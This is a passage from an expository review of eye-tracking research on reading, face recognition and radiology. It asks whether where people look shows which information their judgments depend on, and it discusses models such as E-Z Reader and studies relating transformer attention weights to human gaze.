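The stages vary in length from one fixation to the next, so the model would often skip the second word too. The last row reflects a rule that, with a probability equal to the word's predictability, treats the word as guessed and sets the duration of the familiarity check to zero. Retrieving a meaning still takes time, but the decision to skip no longer depends on how long the word takes to recognise. Fixation time is therefore zero whether E-Z Reader skips a word because it has recognised it or because it has guessed it.

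### One word at a time or several?

Reichle and colleagues assume that readers attend to one word at a time. In rival models such as SWIFT and Glenmore, readers process several words at once, with attention strongest near the point of fixation.

The two views differ on whether the next word affects how long the eyes stay on the current one. If attention moves on only after the reader has identified a word, the meaning or frequency of the next word should have no effect. Some studies have found such effects, mostly in large collections of data from ordinary reading, but controlled experiments usually have not. Rayner suspects that many of the apparent effects come from saccades that fall short. A reader aims for the next word, lands on the end of the current one, and processes the word she was aiming for. He also points out that English readers typically get no preview benefit from the word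 after next, which is easier to explain if they process words in order. Rayner helped develop E-Z Reader, so he is not neutral, but the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled evidence is reasonable.

The Spanish experiments are relevant to the same dispute because readers must know something about both "el" and "mesa" to notice that they disagree. Serrano-Carot and Angele point out that the lack of an effect on skipping is consistent with a model in which readers process words one at a time, but also with a parallel model in which grammatical information arrives too late to guide the eyes.

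Researchers disagree about whether readers process words one at a time or several at once, but both sides accept that readers process words they are not fixating. On either view, we cannot assign all the time of a fixation to the word under it.

### A network that skips words and rebuilds the text

Hahn and Keller proposed that readers balance accurate understanding against economy of attention, fixating only the words they cannot infer and skipping the rest. To test this, they built a neural network that reads a text in sequences of 50 words. For each word, an attention module passes either the word or a blank to a reader network, which predicts what will come next and compresses the whole sequence into a list of numbers. A decoder then tries to reproduce the full text from those numbers, including the words that the reader network never received.

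Training minimises the following total:

Loss = prediction error + reconstruction error + 5 × number of words passed on

Hahn and Keller first trained the reader and decoder on about 200 million words of newspaper text with random gaps. They then held these two parts fixed and trained the attention module to choose the gaps. Neither stage used eye-tracking data. The table gives the network's reconstruction error for the Dundee texts as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the decoder is choosing between.

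| Words passed on | Share of text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 100% | 1.6 |
| Words chosen by the attention module | 60% | 4.5 |
| Words with the highest surprisal | 62% | 34 |
| Words that human readers fixated | 61% | 39 |
| Longest words | 62% | 40 |
| Random words | 62% | 56 |

The attention module learned to leave out words that the decoder could restore. Reconstruction from the words that people fixated was much worse, no better than from words selected by length. (The figure falls to 31 if every gap in the eye-tracking data counts as a fixation.) People may skip inefficiently, or they may have been reading for something other than exact recall. But the network's reader also receives nothing from a skipped word, while human readers can often identify it from the preview, so they can skip words that they could not have inferred.

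The network predicted moderately well whether a reader would fixate or skip a word, with 63.7 per cent accuracy compared with 52.6 per cent for random guesses. A simple rule based on word length reached 68.4 per cent, close to the 69.5 per cent reached by predicting one person's fixations from another's. Hahn and Keller showed that a pattern resembling human skipping can emerge from a pressure to read less. However, their reconstruction error has no term for how much a mistake changes the meaning. Restoring "not" as "now" counts as one wrong word, the same as restoring the wrong preposition.

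### What a zero in the record can mean

Some words have a reading time of zero only because of the measure used. If a reader skips a word and comes back to it, the word has no gaze duration but does have a total reading time. When the total reading time is also zero, there are three possibilities, with different consequences for a decision.

A reader might skip "not" in "I would not recommend Fitzgerald's documentary" and still judge the review to be negative. She may have identified the word while looking at "would", in which case her verdict can depend on it as fully as if she had fixated it. Or she may have guessed it, perhaps from complaints in the rest of the page. Her verdict then depends on those complaints, and she would have reached it whatever the word was. She may also have missed the word and judged the film from something else. Her verdict then doesn't depend on "not", even though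 the correct answer does.

Serrano-Carot and Angele describe work by Staub and colleagues in which readers often failed to notice that a short function word such as "of" or "to" was missing or repeated. When they missed the error, their eye movements showed no detectable disruption. Staub and colleagues suggest that readers infer what the writer meant and correct the text as they read.

The eye-movement record shows zero fixations on a skipped word whether the reader identified it, guessed it or missed it, but changing the word can separate the first possibility from the other two. One group reads "I would not recommend Fitzgerald's documentary" and another reads "I would now recommend Fitzgerald's documentary", and the researcher compares the verdicts of those who never fixated the third word. If the verdicts differ between the groups, many of these readers must have identified the word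 without looking at it. If the verdicts are the same, most of these readers guessed the word or missed it.

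## Reading to answer a question

Changing "not" to "now" tests whether a verdict depends on one word. Other experiments keep the text the same and change what readers want to find out. If people look longer at a sentence when it answers their question than when it doesn't, the length and rarity of its words can't explain the difference. These experiments provide the strongest evidence from reading that gaze reflects what matters for a task.

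### The same paragraph with and without the question

For *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) recorded 269 people reading newspaper articles one paragraph at a time. The readers answered a multiple-choice question about each paragraph after it had left the screen. One group saw the question before reading the paragraph, and the other only afterwards. For each question, annotators had marked a critical span, the part of the paragraph that a reader needs to answer it. The span doesn't contain the answer word for word, so readers had to interpret it.

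People who knew the question looked longer at words inside the critical span than at words outside it. People who didn't know the question spent slightly less time on the words inside. Both groups read the same paragraphs, so the difficulty of the words can't explain why only the first group favoured the span.

*Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention* (Hahn and Keller, 2018) extended the pair's model of word skipping to cover the effects of a reader's task. A question-answering module replaces the part that reproduced the text, so the model is penalized for skipping a word only if the word would have helped with the answer. The model predicts that people will skip different words when their task changes, and an eye-tracking experiment confirmed this. Malmaud and colleagues describe the experiment's materials as news articles with questions whose answers were names. People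 looked longer at the correct name if they had seen the question first.

Malmaud and colleagues also used their recordings to train RoBERTa, a language model, to do two things at once: answer the questions and predict how readers had divided their time among the words. Training minimised this total:

Loss = (1 − α) × answer error + α × gaze error

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gaze counts. The model answered more questions correctly when it learned from the gaze of people who knew the question than from the gaze of people who didn't. It also did better than a model that learned from the marked spans. Gaze recorded during a task therefore contains information about relevance that ordinary reading times lack. But gaze can help a model by showing it where to look, even if the readers were only searching there.

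### More time on the evidence or less on the rest

Readers who knew the question also finished the paragraph sooner, which makes the share of looking time they spent on the critical span harder to interpret. Suppose a paragraph has 120 words, 20 of them in the critical span. Without the question, a reader spends 300 milliseconds on every word, so she spends 6 of 36 seconds, or 17 per cent, on the span. With the question, she still spends 300 milliseconds on each word in the span but only 200 on each of the others. She now spends 6 of 26 seconds, or 23 per cent, on the span, so its share has risen by more than a third although she has looked at it for no longer.

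Results from the larger OneStop collection suggest that hurrying through the rest of the text is an important part of the effect. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024) trained programs to tell whether a reader had seen the question in advance, using a recording of that reader's eye movements over one paragraph. The best single program was right 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 59 per cent for a program that used only the average reading time per word. Each participant read in only one condition, so a program could have learned to recognise people instead of their goals, but that can't explain the best program's 88.2 per cent accuracy on new readers and new paragraphs.

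Given only the first 5 per cent of the fixations, about 1.5 seconds of reading, the program was right 77.6 per cent of the time. Most readers would not have reached the critical span by then, so the program must have relied on a general manner of reading. Shubi and colleagues analysed which recordings it classified correctly and found that reading speed before and after the critical span was especially important. People who had seen the question were easier to identify if they read those parts quickly.

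*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) examines whether eye movements show what information a reader is looking for, which is harder to determine than whether she is looking for something. It uses data from the OneStop readers who saw a question before reading. They answered 486 questions about 162 paragraphs, with three questions per paragraph and 20 people per question. Each question has its own critical span, so researchers can compare people who wanted different information from the same text. Because all of these people were searching, researchers can't identify a reader's question from a general tendency to read faster.

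### Eight hundred exam questions

*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a word's relevance to a question predicts how long readers look at it. The 800 passages, each 117 to 456 words long and paired with one question, came from a collection of English exams for Chinese schools. Local questions asked about a cause, a fact or an inference from specific information. Global questions asked for the theme, the best title or the writer's purpose. Participants read the question, then the passage, then chose one of four answers. The longer they spent on the passage, the less they were paid for a correct answer.

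To measure relevance, Zou and colleagues asked at least 26 other people per passage to mark up to five key words that helped to answer the question. For each set of key words, another person tried to answer from those words alone. The researchers discarded the sets that failed and scored each word as follows:

Relevance of a word = number of remaining sets that include it ÷ number of remaining sets

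If 20 sets remain and 15 of them include "drought", its relevance is 0.75.

This check resembles the sufficiency test for models, so the scores are better grounded than most rationales. From the key words alone, people answered 75.9 per cent of local questions and 67.6 per cent of global questions correctly, while participants who read the whole passages averaged 77.9 per cent. However, some questions may need no evidence from the passage. Malmaud and colleagues report that RoBERTa answered 47 per cent of the questions in the exam collection correctly without seeing the passage, when chance is 25 per cent. Testing people with only the questions and options would show how much the key words contributed.

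Zou and colleagues ran four experiments with 162 participants in total. The first used all 800 passages and presented each type of question separately. The others used 96 of the passages and mixed the question types. The p-values in the table come from a preprint of the study, *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021), and are from tests of whether relevance predicted total reading time.

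| Readers | Saw the question first | Words per minute | *p*, local questions | *p*, global questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese students, one question type at a time | Yes | 457 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Chinese students, mixed types | Yes | 298 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Native English speakers, mixed types | Yes | 506 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Chinese students, mixed types | No | 225 | 0.228 | 0.003 |

The last experiment is a control, needed because relevant words tend to be long content words, which people look at for longer whatever their task. When students read the passages without knowing the question, relevance to local questions no longer predicted their reading times. The effect in the other experiments must therefore have come from knowing the question.

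The evidence for global questions is weaker. In the preprint, relevance to these questions predicted reading time even when the students had not seen the questions. This makes sense, because words that reveal a passage's theme are likely to interest any careful reader. There was also no detectable difference (*p* = 0.496) in how well relevance to global questions predicted reading times between native speakers who knew the question and students who didn't. These were different kinds of readers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the question, but it gives little reason to think that long looks at thematic words reveal which question a reader has in mind.

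### How much relevance adds to the other predictors

Relevance still predicted reading time after Zou and colleagues removed the effects of word length, frequency, surprisal and layout (a word's position on the screen and in the passage). They tested the result against 500 random shuffles of the reading times, so the smallest possible p-value, before correction for multiple comparisons, is 1 in 501, or about 0.002. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but this p-value doesn't measure its size.

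A comparison with language models gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Zou and colleagues used three transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each had 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights per layer, which gives 144 weights for each word in a passage. The researchers used a regression on these weights to predict how long people looked at each word, and tested it on passages they had not used to fit it. The table shows approximate correlations between predicted and actual reading times in the first experiment.

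| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of each word to the words of the question | 0.2 |
| Attention weights of an older, recurrent network | 0.1 |
| Attention weights of untrained transformers | 0.3 |
| Attention weights of transformers trained on general text | 0.5 |
| Transformer weights, after removing layout and word properties | 0.3 |
| Transformer weights, after also removing relevance | 0.2 |

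Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains. After general training, the transformers' attention weights explained about 25 per cent of the variance in reading times. After the researchers removed the effects of layout and word properties, the weights explained about 9 per cent of the remaining variance. After they also removed the effect of relevance, the weights explained about 4 per cent of what was then left. Relevance therefore accounts for some of the match between gaze and attention weights, but layout and word properties account for more. Averaging over readers probably raises all of these percentages, as with Just and Carpenter's figures.

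The untrained transformers show that attention weights can correlate with reading time even when they carry no information about which words answer the question. Their internal numbers were random, yet the correlation was still about 0.3. One probable reason is that these models divide words into pieces. A model might split "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", and Zou and colleagues added up the weights of the pieces. Even if every piece has the same weight, long words will tend to have higher totals, and people also spend more time reading long words.

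Additional training on exam questions improved the match for local questions but not for global ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that people and models distribute attention in similar ways because both have adapted to the same task. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that the regression had 144 coefficients, all fitted to human gaze, so it did not test a single distribution that was best for the task. Zou and colleagues responded by taking a simple average of the 144 weights, which still correlated with reading time at 0.3. The reviewer also questioned the original estimates of frequency and surprisal because they came from much less text than the transformers had learned from. Zou and colleagues recalculated both from larger sources and got similar results.

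Even a perfect match wouldn't show what the answers depended on. That would require a test with altered passages. Zou and colleagues point out that different models may solve the task in different ways, only some of which may produce human-like attention.

### First reading and rereading

Zou and colleagues measured how long people looked at a word when they first read it (gaze duration) and how many times they returned to it, leaving out words that no one reread. Gaze duration depended mainly on the word's ordinary properties. The word's relevance to the question had a significantly larger effect on the number of returns than on gaze duration.

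Relevance affects rereading more than gaze duration, but it can affect both. Zou and colleagues write at one point that relevance affects only rereading, but their preprint shows that it also predicted gaze duration in the first experiment (*p* = 0.002). Some readers may recognise useful information as soon as they reach it. Rereading is still better for detecting relevance than gaze duration, which Just and Carpenter used. Total reading time combines the effect of the question with the time any reader needs to recognise the word.

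*Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* offers a possible explanation, using a model in which readers choose eye movements that improve comprehension with the least time and effort. Individual fixations help them recognise words, while their goals for the whole text affect what they remember and reread. A reader often can't know how useful a sentence is until she has understood it, so it makes sense that the question influences her second look more than her first.

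### Skilled readers show less of the effect

Relevance affected native speakers less than it affected the Chinese students who did the same task, although the two groups answered about the same number of questions correctly. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers can take in relevant information without spending extra time on it, and may give it priority without moving their eyes to it.

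Research on perspective has produced a similar pattern. In these experiments, people read a text with a point of view in mind that makes only some sentences relevant. Zou and colleagues report that studies of readers with a given goal or perspective, including those by Kaakinen, Hyönä and Keenan, have found mixed results on whether people spend more time on the relevant sentences. Kaakinen, Hyönä and Keenan proposed that relevance affects reading time less in people with a larger working memory, who can keep more information in mind at once, and when the topic is familiar.

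Gaze is less useful for finding the evidence behind a fluent reader's answer. Her answer may depend on a sentence as much as a struggling reader's does, but her eye movements will distinguish it less clearly from the rest of the text.

### Use, search, checking and memory

A reader may look at the evidence for a long time because she is working out the answer from it, because her search ended there, or because she has gone back to check an answer she had already reached. She may also be memorising the sentence, since the options appeared only after the passage in both the newspaper and exam experiments.

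The accuracy scores from the newspaper experiment suggest that much of the extra time spent on the critical span was unnecessary. Readers who knew the question in advance answered 86.9 per cent of questions correctly. Those who didn't spent no extra time on the span and still answered 81.9 per cent correctly. If the annotators were right that the span is essential, most of the second group's correct answers also depended on it, apart from lucky guesses, so the two groups relied on the same evidence but looked at it for different lengths of time.

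Comparing people who answered correctly with people who didn't gives only limited evidence that readers use what they look at. Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023), in *WebQAmGaze*, found that longer fixation on the relevant part of a text went with correct answers. But when participants already knew the question, they had to press a key as soon as they found the answer, so a successful search would normally end with their eyes on the relevant words. Attentive people may also both look longer and answer better. Malmaud and colleagues and Zou and colleagues analysed gaze only from people who answered correctly, so their data don't allow this comparison.

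Having people read the same text with and without the question shows that the question changed where they looked. To find out whether they used what they saw, researchers also need to change the information in the text. Suppose a paragraph explains that a museum closed after a fire, and the question asks why it closed. Half the readers get a version that says "flood" instead. If 90 per cent answer "fire" after reading the first version and 10 per cent do after reading the second, changing the word reduced the share of "fire" answers by 80 percentage points.

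The researchers can then divide the readers of each version into those who looked at the word for a long time and those who looked briefly. If the difference between versions is 80 points in both groups, looking time does not indicate how much people relied on the word. If it is 95 points among the long lookers and 65 among the others, looking time is at least associated with dependence. Attentive people might both look longer and rely more on the word, so a firmer test would vary how long the word stays visible.

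Removing the evidence at different times would help separate the other explanations. If the critical span is missing from the start, any extra time that readers spend on other plausible sentences must come from searching, because the answer isn't there. The newspaper questions suit this test because each has a second marked passage that supports a wrong option. The computer could instead hide the critical span once the reader has read it and moved on. If these readers give the same answers as readers who can return to the span, rereading it is probably only a check. If they make more mistakes, they needed the second look, either to understand the evidence or to remember it.

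## Recognising faces: where people look and which features they use

Measuring what information people use, independently of where they look, is easier with faces than with text. Every face has the same few features in roughly the same places, so an experimenter can hide an eye or a mouth and check whether people still recognise the person. The results suggest that people often look at one part of a face while relying on others.

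### Equal accuracy from different fixations

Studies since 1965 had recorded Western viewers' gaze moving in a triangle between the eyes and mouth of a face, and researchers took this pattern to be universal. In *Culture Shapes How We Look at Faces*, Blais, Jack and colleagues (2008) recorded the eye movements of Western and East Asian observers as they learned faces, recognised them and sorted them by race. The Western observers' fixations formed the usual triangle, but the East Asian observers looked more at the centre of the face, around the nose. Both groups recognised faces about equally well.

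When recognising faces, Western observers looked at the eyes and East Asian observers looked at the nose. Earlier research, mostly with Western observers, had found that people identify a face by its eyes and to some extent its mouth, while the nose contributes little. The East Asian observers may therefore have used the eyes while fixating the nose, much as readers take in the next word before fixating it.

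The difference between the groups also depends on the task. *Culture modulates face scanning during dyadic social interactions* reports that when faces show emotion, East Asians look more at the eyes and Westerners look more at the mouth, so a social norm against eye contact can't fully explain the fixations on the nose. Gingras, Estéphan and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants*, describe the cultural contrast as robust, but *What is socially constructed about race* cites cross-cultural studies in which the groups looked at faces in the same way.

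### Limiting what each fixation can reveal

Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the ‘Spotlight’ Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, controlled how much of the face people could see during each fixation. Thirty Western and 30 East Asian young adults each completed four rounds, two with Western faces and two with East Asian faces. In each round they learned 14 faces, shown one at a time for 10 seconds, and 30 seconds later judged which of 28 faces were familiar. The familiar faces had a different expression the second time, so people had to recognise the person and not just the picture.

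The computer showed the face only through a soft-edged circular aperture centred on where the person was looking, and blacked out the rest. The aperture's position updated about every 11 milliseconds. In each group, the aperture was 2 degrees wide for ten people, 5 degrees for ten and 8 degrees for ten. The whole picture was about 15 degrees across, so the face appeared as large as a real one seen from 70 centimetres away.

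| Aperture | Visible while fixating the nose | Where Western observers looked | Where East Asian observers looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | Neither eyes nor mouth | Eyes, partly mouth | Eyes |
| 5° | Neither eyes nor mouth | Eyes, partly mouth | Eyes, partly mouth |
| 8° | Both eyes and mouth | Eyes, partly mouth | Nose |

Western observers looked at the same features at every aperture size. East Asian observers looked at the nose only when they could see the eyes and mouth from there. With smaller apertures they looked at the eyes instead, although they could still have looked at the nose, which suggests they had not been relying on the nose itself. Accuracy rose as the aperture widened, with no significant difference between the groups. Caldara and colleagues infer that both groups also use the same information in ordinary viewing, and differ only in where they look to collect it.

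Of the three apertures, the 5-degree one supports this inference best, because people performed above chance and could see little beyond the feature they were fixating, though there were only ten people in each group. With the 2-degree aperture, both groups performed at chance and looked at the eyes even when they answered wrongly. Their fixations show which features they sought out, but not which features can produce a correct answer. The 8-degree aperture let people see several features at once, so a fixation on the nose doesn't show which features they used. To find out, an experimenter would have to blank out the eyes while people were looking at the nose.

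### Revealing the face at random

Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns published a more direct measure, called Bubbles, in 2001. A mask covers the face except for a few small, soft-edged holes in random places, and the holes move to new places on every trial. After many trials, the researchers compare how often people were right when a given patch was visible and when it was hidden:

Effect of a patch = *p*(correct | patch visible) − *p*(correct | patch hidden)

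Suppose an eye is visible in 400 of 1,000 trials, and the observer is right in 340 of those 400 and in 390 of the other 600. Her accuracy is 85 per cent with the eye visible and 65 per cent with it hidden, so the effect of the eye is 20 percentage points. If her accuracy is 73 per cent whether or not a patch of cheek is visible, the effect of the cheek is zero. Because the holes are random, the trials being compared should not differ systematically in any other way. An effect measured like this is close to the definition of dependence, and measuring it doesn't require an eye tracker. LIME uses a similar procedure to explain a model's output.

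According to Caldara and colleagues, studies of this kind with Western observers found that recognition depends on the eyes and partly on the mouth. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* used reverse correlation, another method of estimating which features influence people's answers. The eyes had the largest weights, followed by the mouth and eyebrows. A statistical classifier designed to distinguish the faces as well as possible ranked the features similarly, but gave the eyes less weight than people did.

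In the aperture experiment, observers choose what to reveal, so the results show which features they look for. But an observer could keep looking at a feature that doesn't improve her accuracy, as both groups may have done with the 2-degree aperture. Bubbles reveals parts of the face at random, so its results show which features help observers.

Bubbles needs many more trials than the aperture does. The effect it measures for a single patch is also an average over everything else that happened to be visible. If people recognise someone from the distance between the eyes and mouth, neither feature may help much alone, and researchers would have to analyse pairs of patches to find this out. The same problem arose when deleting "not" and "bad" together had a different effect from deleting each word separately.

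### Does the aperture create the strategy it measures?

Hiding most of a face may make people look at it differently. People usually need about five fixations to recognise a face, but with the apertures they made between 18 and 21. They also lost the usual advantage in recognising faces of their own race. East Asian observers may have looked at the eyes because a small aperture left them no better option, not because they use the eyes in ordinary viewing. Caldara and colleagues accept that their method alters the information available, but point out that methods such as Bubbles do too.

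*When East Meets West* (Miellet, He and colleagues, 2012) gives a partial answer. In its experiment, a blind spot followed the observer's eyes, covering the point of fixation and leaving the rest of the face visible. Fifteen Western and fifteen East Asian observers were each tested with no blind spot and with blind spots of 2, 5 and 8 degrees. The blind spot should force Westerners to look elsewhere if they normally take in the eyes and mouth by looking straight at them, but covering the nose should matter little to East Asians if they normally take in those features while looking at the nose.

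The results matched both predictions. As the blind spot grew, Westerners moved their fixations from the eyes and mouth towards the centre of the face, while East Asians kept looking at the centre. With the largest blind spot, the groups no longer differed consistently in where they looked. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups as the blind spot grew.

The Western result alone is weak evidence about ordinary viewing, because anyone who loses sight of the eyes on fixating them has a reason to look elsewhere. The East Asian result is more informative, because these observers behaved almost as they did without a blind spot even though they could not see what they were fixating. They could hardly have been relying on fine detail at that point. The smaller blind spots provide a cleaner test of this than the largest, which was 8 degrees wide. An aperture of that width centred on the nose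 had revealed the eyes and mouth, so the blind spot must have covered at least part of them.

Miellet, Vizioli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping Face Recognition Information Use across Cultures*, tried to make the viewing conditions more natural. Their aperture started each fixation at 2 degrees and widened by 1 degree every 25 milliseconds, reaching 14 degrees after 300 milliseconds. Outside it, people saw an average of all the faces in the experiment instead of a black background, which helped them aim their eyes without revealing whose face it was. The 15 Western observers averaged 3.8 fixations per face and the 15 East Asian observers averaged 4.6, much closer to ordinary viewing. The usual difference between the groups in where they looked also appeared.

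This experiment also qualified the claim that both groups use the same information. Miellet and colleagues concluded that Westerners take in fine detail from the eyes and mouth, while East Asians take in a coarser image of the same features. But they calculated these images from the fixations and the known loss of sharpness away from the centre of vision. They also assumed that people keep looking at a point until they have enough information from it, which is a version of the eye-mind assumption. The images therefore show what people could have seen, but not whether their answers depended on it.

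An earlier experiment by the same group blended two famous faces so that the fine detail at the point of fixation came from one person and the coarse image in the rest of the visual field came from the other. Each of the Western observers sometimes named the person they were looking at directly and sometimes the one visible only around that point, depending partly on where their first fixation landed. Fixations alone would have looked like evidence that the observer recognised the directly viewed face, even on trials when they recognised the other one.

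### Why people look just below the eyes

Most people first fixate on a face just below the eyes, at a point with little detail. The location of this fixation matters because recognition is fast. *Initial eye gaze to faces and its functional consequence on face identification* describes work by Hsiao and Cottrell in which accuracy peaked after two fixations, and the first provided most of the information.

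In *Looking just below the eyes is optimal across face recognition tasks*, Peterson and Eckstein (2012) proposed that people look just below the eyes because it is the best single place from which to see the rest of the face. They tested this with a foveated ideal observer, a computer model that makes the best possible use of the information available to an eye that sees sharply at the centre of its view and less clearly around it.

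To see how such a model works, suppose it has to decide which of ten people is in a picture. It begins with a possible fixation point, *k*, and degrades the picture as human vision would from there, keeping fine detail near *k* and only coarse shapes farther away. It also adds random noise, because vision is imperfect. For each of the ten people, it then calculates how likely that person's face would be to produce this degraded picture, *x*, and applies Bayes' rule:

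*p*(person *i* | *x*, *k*) = *p*(*x* | person *i*, *k*) × *p*(person *i*) ÷ *p*(*x* | *k*)

The model outputs the most probable person. Running it on many pictures gives its accuracy for fixation point *k*, and repeating this for other points gives a map of accuracy over the whole face. The peak of the map is where people should look to recognise as many faces as possible.

The model correctly predicted that people would look just below the eyes, with moderate differences between judging identity, emotion and gender. Two simpler models failed. One left out the blur outside central vision and predicted fixations on the region with the most information. The other predicted fixations on the centre of the face. The successful model needed to include both how information is distributed over the face and how vision blurs away from its centre.

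A simplified calculation shows how a point with no feature on it can be the best place to look. Suppose each eye provides 3.5 units of information, the mouth 2 and the tip of the nose 1. The eyes are 5 degrees apart, and the nose and mouth are 3 and 6 degrees below the midpoint between them. At a distance of *d* degrees from fixation, a viewer gets this share of a feature's information:

Share available = 16 ÷ (16 + *d*²)

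All these numbers are invented, and the real model compares whole pictures instead of adding up features.

| Fixation point | From both eyes | From the nose | From the mouth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one eye | 4.87 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 5.93 |
| Midway between the eyes | 5.03 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 6.29 |
| 1° below the midpoint | 4.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 6.40 |
| Tip of the nose | 3.58 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 5.86 |
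| Mouth | 1.92 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 4.56 |

A viewer who looks straight at one eye sees it sharply but sees the other poorly. If she looks slightly below the midpoint between the eyes, she loses a little detail from the eyes but gains more from the nose and mouth. She then gets three-quarters of her information from the eyes and none from the spot she is fixating. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2012), where Peterson and Eckstein worked, people need vision close to the fovea to see the fine details around the eyes, but they can read a larger feature such as the mouth without looking straight at it.

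Peterson and Eckstein also told people where to look. UCSB's *To Get the Best Look at a Person's Face* reports that participants did worse when they had to fixate places such as the forehead or the mouth. Where people fixate therefore affects which information they can use, even from other parts of the face.

The best point to look at varies from person to person. *A preference to look closer to the eyes* estimates that about 90 per cent of people prefer to look just below the eyes and about 10 per cent nearer the mouth. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction* describes another experiment, in which Peterson and Eckstein first let people look freely, then showed them faces for 200 milliseconds while they held their gaze on a set point. People who preferred to look at the nose did worse when they had to look at the eyes, and vice versa. An average map of everyone's fixations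 would not show the best point for either group.

People who look lower on the face don't necessarily rely on lower features, because they may be better at seeing the eyes without looking directly at them. Older adults often look at the nose when identifying a face. According to Cui, Firooz and colleagues in *Age-Related Difference in Peripheral Information Benefits for Face Perception*, it remains unclear whether older adults make up for this by using more information from outside central vision.

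### The eyes' starting point changes where they go

Fixations also depend on where the gaze starts, which is unrelated to the face or the task. In *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing* (Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues, 2012), 20 people studied 40 faces and later tried to pick them out from among 80. Before each face appeared, participants held their gaze on a dot for a total of 1.5 seconds. The dot was above, below, left of, right of or in the middle of where the features would appear.

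When people started from one of the four outer positions, their first fixation landed near the centre of the face, slightly towards the side where they had started. Their next few fixations tended to land on the opposite side. Averaged over all starting positions, people favoured the left side of the face, which earlier studies had attributed to the way the brain processes faces. But when people started on the left, they favoured the right side. Starting in the middle caused a different problem, as people waited longer before moving their eyes, probably because they were already taking in the face from a point the experimenter had chosen.

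Averaging can also produce a preferred location where hardly anyone looks. Hsiao and Cottrell concluded that the centre of the nose was the best place to fixate, after averaging fixation positions across trials in which gaze started above or below the face. In Arizpe and colleagues' data, first fixations landed near the bridge of the nose when gaze started above the face and near the tip when it started below. These positions were reversed on the second fixation. Both times the average was near the centre of the nose, but very few fixations landed there.

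People still looked mostly around the eyes from every starting position, so fixations may give a rough idea of which region of a face matters. Arizpe and colleagues warn mainly against drawing conclusions from exact fixation locations, such as one eye instead of the other.

Starting position had no detectable effect on how accurately or quickly people recognised the faces. They may have taken in similar information from different points, or many different sets of fixations may provide enough information. This seems to conflict with Peterson and Eckstein's finding that accuracy falls when people look in the wrong place, but a poor first fixation does less harm when people can make another. Peterson and Eckstein's later experiment allowed only a 200-millisecond view from a fixed point, whereas Arizpe and colleagues' participants could move their eyes freely, for up to 10 seconds while learning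 a face and for one second when tested on it.

Arizpe, Walsh and Baker (2015), in *Characteristic visuomotor influences on eye-movement patterns to faces*, compared left and right starting positions again, with 14 people who could not predict where the picture would appear. Their later fixations still tended towards the side opposite the start, and did the same with pictures of butterflies, so the effect is not specific to faces. This time, people recognised faces better after starting on the left. The researchers attribute this to the right half of the brain, which receives the left side of the visual field and is better at perceiving faces. When people start on the left, the face is at first to the right of fixation, but their later fixations towards its right side leave more of it in the left visual field. The sample was small, but the result suggests that starting position can sometimes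 affect what people take in as well as where they look.

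## Radiologists who look at an abnormality and do not report it

In the face experiments, people often relied on features they were not looking at directly. Radiologists sometimes do the reverse, looking straight at a tumour on an X-ray without reporting it. Researchers can study these mistakes closely by choosing images in which they already know where the abnormality is and comparing its location with the radiologist's gaze and report.

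### Sorting misses by looking time

In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. They sorted the missed nodules by dwell time, the total time the eyes spent on or near a spot. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues report in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019) that a fixation counted toward dwell time only if it fell within 2.8 degrees of a nodule, and that the researchers used a cut-off of 600 milliseconds to separate short looks from long ones.

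| Type of miss | Time spent looking at the nodule | What the researchers inferred | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | None | The radiologist never found the spot | 30% |
| Recognition error | Up to 600 ms | She did not pick the nodule out from its background | 25% |
| Decision error | Over 600 ms | She noticed it and judged it to be normal | 45% |

Clinicians had therefore looked at about 70 per cent of the nodules they missed. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that several other studies found similar proportions.

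The eye tracker records only looking times, so researchers have to infer the type of error. Calling a miss a search error assumes that radiologists can't see a nodule more than 2.8 degrees from where they are looking. But when Carmody and colleagues showed people chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, placing the nodule 5 degrees from fixation only halved the detection rate. Distinguishing recognition errors from decision errors relies on a version of the eye-mind assumption, that a long look is a sign the radiologist was considering the nodule.

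Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found that a failure to look could explain even fewer misses. Seven experienced radiologists examined 120 chest images and missed 27 per cent of the 81 nodules. The researchers tracked the eyes of four of them on 45 of the images. These four fixated every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they detected. The missed nodules were no harder to see than the detected ones, by a measure that combined size, contrast and sharpness of outline.

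### The cut-off decides the type of error

Later researchers have used different cut-offs. Manning and colleagues counted a miss as a possible failure of detection if the radiologist looked at the abnormality for 1 second or less. Wolfe used 500 milliseconds in a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *Image perception*, which also showed the errors as a continuum.

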